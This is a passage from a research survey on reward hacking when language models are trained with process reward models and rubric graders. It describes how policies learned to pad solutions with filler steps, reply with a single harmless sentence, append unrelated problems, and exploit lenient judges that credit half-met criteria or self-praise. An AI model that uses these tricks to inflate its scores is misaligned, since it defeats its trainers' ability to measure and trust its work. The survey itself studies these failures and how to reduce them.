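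They also examined two older remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and normalising the rewards for length. With either remedy, a solution padded with enough repetition could still earn a higher return than the correct original. A fixed penalty of 0.5 per step would leave each filler step in the example with a net reward of 0.45.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rank solutions by their lowest step score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule in training and call the method PURE. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its return, and later steps receive zero.

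They implement this by weighting the scores, so that existing training code can still add them up:

weight of step i = e^(−score of step i / T) / sum of e^(−score of step j / T) over all steps j

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value the paper uses, the wrong step in the example gets 99.7% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to 0.202. Adding ten filler steps raises the sum only to 0.206.

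The next table shows the return of each step in the padded solution under four rules. The returns exclude the reward for the final answer and use exact minimums.

| Rule | Step 1 (0.9) | Step 2 (0.9) | Step 3 (0.2) | Step 4 (0.9) | First filler (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12.4 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Clip, η = 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
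| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Using only positive scores makes the minimum rule seem to treat the wrong step better than the right one after it (0.2 versus 0). Cheng and colleagues' reward model gives wrong steps negative scores, so under their rule a wrong step and the steps leading to it have negative returns.

One of their training examples shows the effect of summing the rewards. The response had three planning steps and six solving steps, several of which were wrong. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The first solving step was right and scored 0.90, but its return was −0.17 because of the errors that followed. Such updates teach a policy to plan without solving. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

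Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Runs that added up step scores collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for right answers. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum rule, training on step scores alone raised the average to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on right-answer rewards. It also matched the accuracy of right-answer rewards on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps.

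The minimum rule with right-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems had the highest average accuracy, 53.3%. This was 5.0 points above right-answer training, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it scored 82.5% and right-answer training scored 60.0%.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the policy eventually stopped attempting the problems and earned high scores by replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or by writing nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer rating each step based on what came before, without detecting that no further steps will follow. A harmless opening therefore scores well even when it is the whole response. The minimum rule probably strengthens the incentive to write short responses, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise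 it. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a low score, a 20-step solution would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

Right-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this, but a run that combined them with doubled step scores collapsed for another reason. At step 361, some long and extremely repetitive responses still ended in the right answer, so the verifier marked them correct, and the policy collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses a reward of 0 when a program detected the repetition, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The process reward model didn't penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

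### Rewards that change the number of steps

Taking an average appears to stop a policy from gaining by length. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that it can encourage either very many steps or only one, depending on the details. Their scorer is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes a short explanation for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and finally gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO under several rewards, one of which was

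reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and used 39 steps later, spreading ordinary additions over several lines. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, their rewards differ only by small amounts like this, and GRPO enlarges those differences.

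Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/K in a solution of K steps, then subtracted the average step reward μ across the whole group and divided by the standard deviation σ. The policy put its entire solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that one correct step earns 1, while each of several steps earns only a fraction. Those fractions still add up to 1, though, so the subtraction must matter too. For a fully correct solution, the terms add up to

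(1 − Kμ) / σ

because the formula subtracts μ once for every step. If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.9/σ, a ten-step solution gets 0 and a twenty-step solution gets −1/σ.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they at first subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. Their policy ended up writing one very long step. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead avoided the bias. A trainer who gives step scores can therefore reward length or brevity unintentionally through the choice of what to divide by and what to subtract.

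A third reward from Rahman and colleagues used the step verdicts as a filter. It reinforced only the correct steps of successful solutions and penalised only the incorrect steps of failed ones. This gave the best accuracy of the variants, averaging 44.0% on three tests. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions kept getting longer. The scorer worked poorly on very long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the filter had little effect.

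### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used a single step's score as the reward instead of a sum. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the only reward came from a process reward model. With Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success at each step, they used the last step's score. With Qwen's model, which looks for the first error, they used the lowest score.

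The paper summarises the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the run with Skywork's model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. In the run with Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

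The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote long solutions that looked sophisticated but were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same, to measure how much of the gain came from style.

| Solutions scored by Skywork's model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

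Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because wrong arguments can contain equations and case distinctions that raise the score however they are worded. The problems were also far too hard for such a small policy, so the flat accuracy doesn't show how training on the same scores would affect accuracy on problems within the policy's ability.

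Before training, the same sort of rewording changed the average score that Skywork's larger model gave ordinary solutions by only 0.02, which suggested that its scores did not depend on style. The 0.169 comes from the smaller Skywork model, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that the policy had learned to use phrasings that the scorer overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

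A search for adversarial text also poorly predicted what training would do. Adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack lowered the score from Qwen's model. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum step score protected Qwen's model, because text that raises one step's score may lower another's. The minimum did not protect against a policy that wrote only a single harmless sentence.

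### Would a perfect scorer have helped?

A hypothetical scorer that always judges correctly whether a step or a whole solution is valid would separate the effects of adding up rewards from the effects of scoring errors.

| What the policy learned | How trainers combined the scores | Would a perfect judge of validity prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filler steps | Sum | No |
| Planning without solving | Sum | No |
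| Splitting steps into smaller ones | Share of correct steps | No |
| Packing everything into one step | Average subtracted for every step | No |
| Writing one harmless sentence | Minimum | No |
| Writing impressive but wrong solutions | Last step only | Yes |

Neither "Understand pattern." nor an addition spread over three lines is false. In the first four rows of the table, the policy gains from how the scores are combined, and a different rule can remove the gain. Errors by real scorers made the problem worse. Gao, Xu and colleagues' model gave positive scores to an emoji, which is not a correct step under any definition.

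A response of one harmless sentence can score well without solving the problem, because the scorer measures only whether each step is valid. This exploit doesn't depend on adding up step scores, and the sentence contains no error. Training therefore also needs a check that the response reaches an answer, which Cheng and colleagues supplied by rewarding right answers.

Only the last row is purely a scoring error. Skywork's model is meant to estimate the chance of success, which is zero for a solution that has already reached a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues report another such error, in which their policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The scorer scored the appended problem instead and gave full marks. This happened even when they used only the final verdict as the reward, so no rule for combining step scores would have prevented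 it. They stopped it by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and later systems

DeepSeek used a learned reward model in reinforcement learning for its earlier mathematics model. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the company trained reasoning with fixed rules instead, comparing final answers with known solutions, running code against tests and checking the format. DeepSeek explained in the R1 paper that learned rewards, whether for outcomes or for steps, may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the process. It kept learned reward models for general requests, where answers could not be graded by fixed rules.

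The same paper lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and its correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. DeepSeek also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model supplied the step rewards. It still found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search.

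The experiments above mostly support DeepSeek's worry about hacking, although they used much smaller models. Their support for its decision to avoid step scores altogether is less clear, because step scores did no harm in several runs that bounded them and also checked final answers.

Later work has usually still based part of the reward on known answers. PRIME (2025) derives step rewards from a model trained only on final outcomes, but Cheng and colleagues note that it still relies heavily on rewards for correct answers. RL Tango trains the scorer alongside the policy, which could help the scorer adapt to new exploits, but it also needs known answers.

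Rahman and colleagues trained a policy without known answers. They generated 16 independent checks of each solution, took a majority vote on every step, and used the results to train their scorer. In their main experiment, the policy's reward was only the scorer's final verdict, with format rules in place. This policy averaged 47.4% across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. It also scored higher on all six when they averaged 16 attempts per problem. The scorer examined every step, but the policy received a single pass or fail, so it could not gain reward simply by changing the number of steps. With a scorer that marked steps without explaining its reasons, the policy averaged 44.1%, which suggests that the explanations contributed most of the advantage.

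### Fading out step rewards on longer tasks

Step feedback should matter most when a task takes many actions, because a single final score otherwise applies to all of them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. Three of the four task types involved selecting, ordering or trimming shots. The fourth, Fine Cut, involved adding sound and transitions, and took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

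One language model scored every turn, and the final result got a separate score from programs or a second language model, depending on the task. The advantage of each turn was

outcome advantage + λ × turn advantage

where the turn advantage compares a turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same point. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout its 50 updates. Another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table gives average scores on new tasks, from 0 to 1, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget before finishing.

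| Training | All tasks | Fine Cut | Out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn rewards with fixed λ | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn rewards faded to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome score fell. The policy made 166 tool calls per attempt, three times as many as with the outcome reward alone, and kept gathering evidence until its budget ran out. It scored 0.482 on shot selection, about the same as if it had selected every shot.

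A likely cause of this failure is that looking at one more frame is reasonable at almost any point, so a judge that considers one turn at a time may keep approving it, even though doing it a hundred times is harmful. Rewards adding up across turns cannot explain the failure, since each turn's advantage includes only that turn's score and the final result's score.

Fading out the turn rewards preserved some of the good behavior. The policy still inspected more frames than with the outcome reward alone, and it usually finished. Almost all the benefit over outcome-only training was on Fine Cut; on the three shorter task types, the policy averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gains more because its attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward treats alike. When the judge rated the untrained model's turns, it rated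 17% of the Fine Cut turns good and 36% bad, while good turns far outnumbered bad ones in the other tasks.

Explicit step rewards may be less necessary for shorter reasoning tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sullivan and Koller that GRPO with an outcome reward already contains an implicit step reward. If several responses in a group begin with the same steps and then diverge, their average reward estimates how good those shared steps were.

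The evidence for fading is still limited, since it comes from only 26 Fine Cut test tasks from six films. Zhao and colleagues also chose the schedule after seeing the outcome score fall in the fixed-λ run. A trainer without a trustworthy outcome score would have seen only the turn rewards, which were still rising.

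## Rubrics: many criteria added into one score

Medical advice, research reports and short stories have no final answer that a program can check, so trainers increasingly grade them with rubrics. A judging model decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list written for that prompt, and the trainer adds the verdicts into one score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers describe using rubric-like criteria, though often only in outline.

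A policy can gain reward from a rubric without improving. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still have faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge's verdict g is 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

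(sum of w × g over desirable criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over faults) / sum of |w| over all criteria

The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1, and avoiding a fault earns as much as meeting a desirable criterion of the same weight.

Suppose a user has burned a finger on a hot pan and asks what to do. The table applies an invented rubric to three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Vague answer | Long answer |
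|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names at least two signs that the burn needs a doctor | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advises covering the burn with a clean dressing | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends ice or butter | −2 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The vague answer mentions running water but not how long to use it. The long answer meets every criterion, but it also tells the user to pop any blisters, which can cause an infection. No criterion mentions blisters, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly still gives the long answer full marks.

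In a GRPO group, the three answers would get advantages of 0, −1.22 and +1.22. If the judge accepts "running water" without the 20 minutes, the vague answer's reward also rises to 1.0. The advantages become −1.41 for the short answer and +0.71 for each of the others, so training discourages the short answer, which is arguably the best of the three.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

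Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. A program generated the rubrics, which averaged 26 criteria each in a sample of 500 prompts.

They did each training run twice, changing only the verifier, the model that judged the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a stronger reference and, like a gold reward, was not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each field.

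Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, meaning those it credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject does not count, which makes the measure conservative.

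| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak verifier and medical prompts, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise without any increase in wrong credits. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong, the rate is 40%. If genuine gains then fall from 60 to 20 while wrong credits stay at 40, the rate rises to 67%. Genuine gains did dwindle under the weak verifier, which probably accounts for part of the rise. In the medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept climbing. Training with the weak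 verifier had therefore improved the policy before the two rewards diverged.

It is less certain that the strong verifier's remaining 15–28% were all errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong verifier scored about 80 out of 100, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The weak verifier scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The panel was clearly better than the weak verifier but hardly better than the strong one, so some of the panel's rejections may have been mistaken.

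HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided a further check on the medical runs. The untrained model scored 0.214. Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain according to the paper's scores, though its text gives 25%. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

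A trainer without an expensive panel needs another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose putting the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampling responses, and measuring how much less probable those responses become once the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score reached by training with the weak verifier without the rubric in the prompt. Much of the policy's shortfall came from not knowing which points the rubric contained.

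### Credit for half-met criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three types. The examples here apply them to the burn rubric.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Running water, but no mention of 20 minutes |
| The judge infers something the response does not state | 34.6% | "Keep an eye on it" counts as naming warning signs |
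| The response is on the right topic but makes a different point | 29.4% | "Protect the finger" counts as advising a clean dressing |

In nearly all errors of the first type, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. The grading instructions required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so unclear instructions were not the cause.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of error types were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as evidence of a general limit on rubric grading. The classification may exaggerate the similarity, though, because GPT-5.4 described every error and a smaller version of it sorted them into types.

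A yes-or-no verdict is too coarse for a compound criterion because it can't record that only half was met. A lenient judge marks a half-met criterion as met, so the policy can earn the full weight by supplying whichever half is easier. Splitting the criterion reduces this problem. If running water and the 20 minutes each had a weight of 2, a judge would have to check the duration separately, and the vague answer would earn credit only for the water. But the vague answer's reward would then be 0.8, the same as the short answer's. Splitting brings back partial credit through the sum, and it also makes the list of criteria longer.

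### Which judging errors training finds first

A real judge has many biases, and nobody knows in advance when a policy will start exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias in each training run. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself.

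They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the bonus had visibly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the feature was associated with good work during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

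| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each task, the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric itself makes successful kinds of response more common, along with any features they tend to share, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, so training on the rubric discouraged it at first.

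How often a feature occurs probably matters too, and the odds ratio does not capture that. Two other settings, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, produced no exploitation. Wang and colleagues think this is because the features were too rare.

Exploitation usually spread fast once it began. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias that the policy discovers late can still do great harm. Self-praise lowered the final HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before training.

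These results come from six runs with an unusually large and simple bonus. If the pattern holds for ordinary judges, credit for half-met criteria should be among the first errors that training exploits, because a response that meets half of a criterion is often fairly good. That would fit the rate of 39% or more that Mahmoud and colleagues found at the first checkpoint under the weak verifier.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

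A better judge can refuse credit for half-met criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that is missing from the rubric. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical model trained under the strong verifier. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without rubrics.

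The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward a response for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical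 answer. Average response length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Adding criteria into one score can encourage a model to include speculative sentences, much as right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 4% of the total score. Including it raises the expected score by 0.4% of the total if nothing penalises errors or padding. Now suppose the rubric also has a criterion, worth 3.6%, that the response contain no false statements. Including the sentence still raises the expected score unless it has more than about an 11% chance of introducing the first error. After the first error, that criterion has already failed, so further errors don't lower the score.

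The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria. The ratings without rubrics were also slanted against longer answers, because the instructions told judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of them. A longer answer would therefore have lost marks for correctness even with no higher share of false claims. Some users might accept more false claims in return for a more complete answer, but a fall in conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 is hard to defend.

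The same model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. This may be because its answers there were much shorter, at about 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench with its more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the rubrics cannot explain the smaller fall in these ratings, since the judges did not use them and the policy had not trained on them.

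Judge quality still mattered. After training with the strong verifier, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Both faults therefore contribute to the decline. A lenient judge gives credit for content that only partly meets the criteria, and the rubric rewards content whether or not it helps the user.

### Removing half credit

Some trainers let the judge give partial credit. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that researches questions online and writes reports. The judge at first gave each criterion 1 if it was fully satisfied, 0.5 if partially satisfied and 0 if not satisfied. Strong judging models agreed with one another and with human experts less often about "partially satisfied" than about the other two labels.

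StepFun therefore converted the three labels into two values. A desirable criterion that is only partly met earns nothing, and a fault that is only partly present counts in full. StepFun says the aim was to make reward signals clearer and to reward low-quality work less.

Keeping the "partially" label may help with compound criteria even though it earns no reward. A judge that can answer only yes or no may round a half-met criterion up to yes. With the third option, it can label the criterion "partially", which the trainer's rule then scores as zero. This works only if the judge notices that something is missing. The low agreement is a good reason to distrust half marks, but it isn't enough to show that a policy trained without them writes better reports.

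Strict marking also removes the reward for partly meeting a criterion. Losing partial credit was a serious problem when programs had to pass every test to score, because whole groups scored zero. It should matter less with rubrics, since responses that all fail one criterion usually differ on some of the others.

Neither labelling scheme adds missing faults to the list. Trainers can add them, but only those they have thought of or already seen. StepFun's rubrics include negative criteria, and *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on instruction following, added criteria against known tricks after its policies began writing long evaluations of their own work to get higher scores from the judge.

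### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric as written but omits a random subset of its criteria at each training step. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and tests use the whole rubric.

Suppose response X leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and response Y leads by half a point on each of eight criteria. If dropout removes half the criteria at each step, both responses lead by 2 points on average. But X's lead is 4 at some steps and 0 at others, with a standard deviation of 2, while Y's has a standard deviation of 0.7. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Because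 the average lead does not change, dropout should do more to slow the learning of shortcuts than to prevent it.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on two other sets of prompts. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's gold scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600, and how far the science score had fallen from its peak by step 600.

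| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science | Fall from peak, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

As expected, dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a trainer who could stop at the peak would have gained little from it. Results for smaller models varied more, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on medicine with 50% dropout. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped. Each condition had only one run.

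The method works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward almost the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, using POW3R, a published method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which responses in a group differ most. Training with it gave an average medical score of 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. They suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those same criteria.

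Both judges grade with rubrics, so the experiment shows little about padding or errors that no criterion covers. Without dropout, every science response late in training reached the length limit.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) start training with one criterion and add another every 100 steps in a planned order, always giving the newest half the weight. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares responses in pairs, and a response's reward is its share of wins. After training on short fiction, a 4-billion-parameter model beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, against 57.5% after training on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence than judgments by another model. The main comparison does not separate the effect of adding criteria gradually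 from that of comparing responses in pairs.

### More distinctions among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimisation depends mainly on whether the reward can tell an excellent response from a merely great one. As training proceeds, the policy produces fewer poor responses, so mistakes in ranking those matter less and mistakes in ranking the best ones matter more. They give a language model strong, varied responses to the same prompt and have it write criteria that distinguish the better ones. They report that refining rubrics this way substantially reduces overoptimisation.

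Rubrics can stop distinguishing between responses once a policy meets nearly all the criteria. By steps 400 to 600, the 8-billion-parameter medical policies in the dropout experiment were earning about 98% of the available reward from their training judge. With so few criteria left to meet, the remaining differences in reward can easily come from judging errors.

This proposal conflicts with rounding scores. *Chasing the Tail* adds distinctions between good responses with similar scores, whereas reward clustering would merge them. Suppose two responses tie on 26 equally weighted criteria, and a new criterion separates them. Their rewards then differ by 1/27, or about 0.04. A rule that merges rewards less than 0.05 apart would erase the new distinction.

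A wrong verdict on any one criterion also produces a gap of 0.04, so a rule based on gap size can't remove the false difference while keeping the real one. The strong verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' study disagreed with the panel on 8% of criteria, or about two verdicts per response on a list of 26. If those were independent errors, the scores of two equally good responses would differ by one to two criteria on average.

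To add useful distinctions, a trainer would therefore have to check that the judge applies each new criterion consistently, perhaps by asking for the verdict several times, and round the score only where it does not. Repetition would reveal random errors, which largely average out over training anyway, but not a judge that always gives full credit for running water, even when the response omits the 20 minutes.
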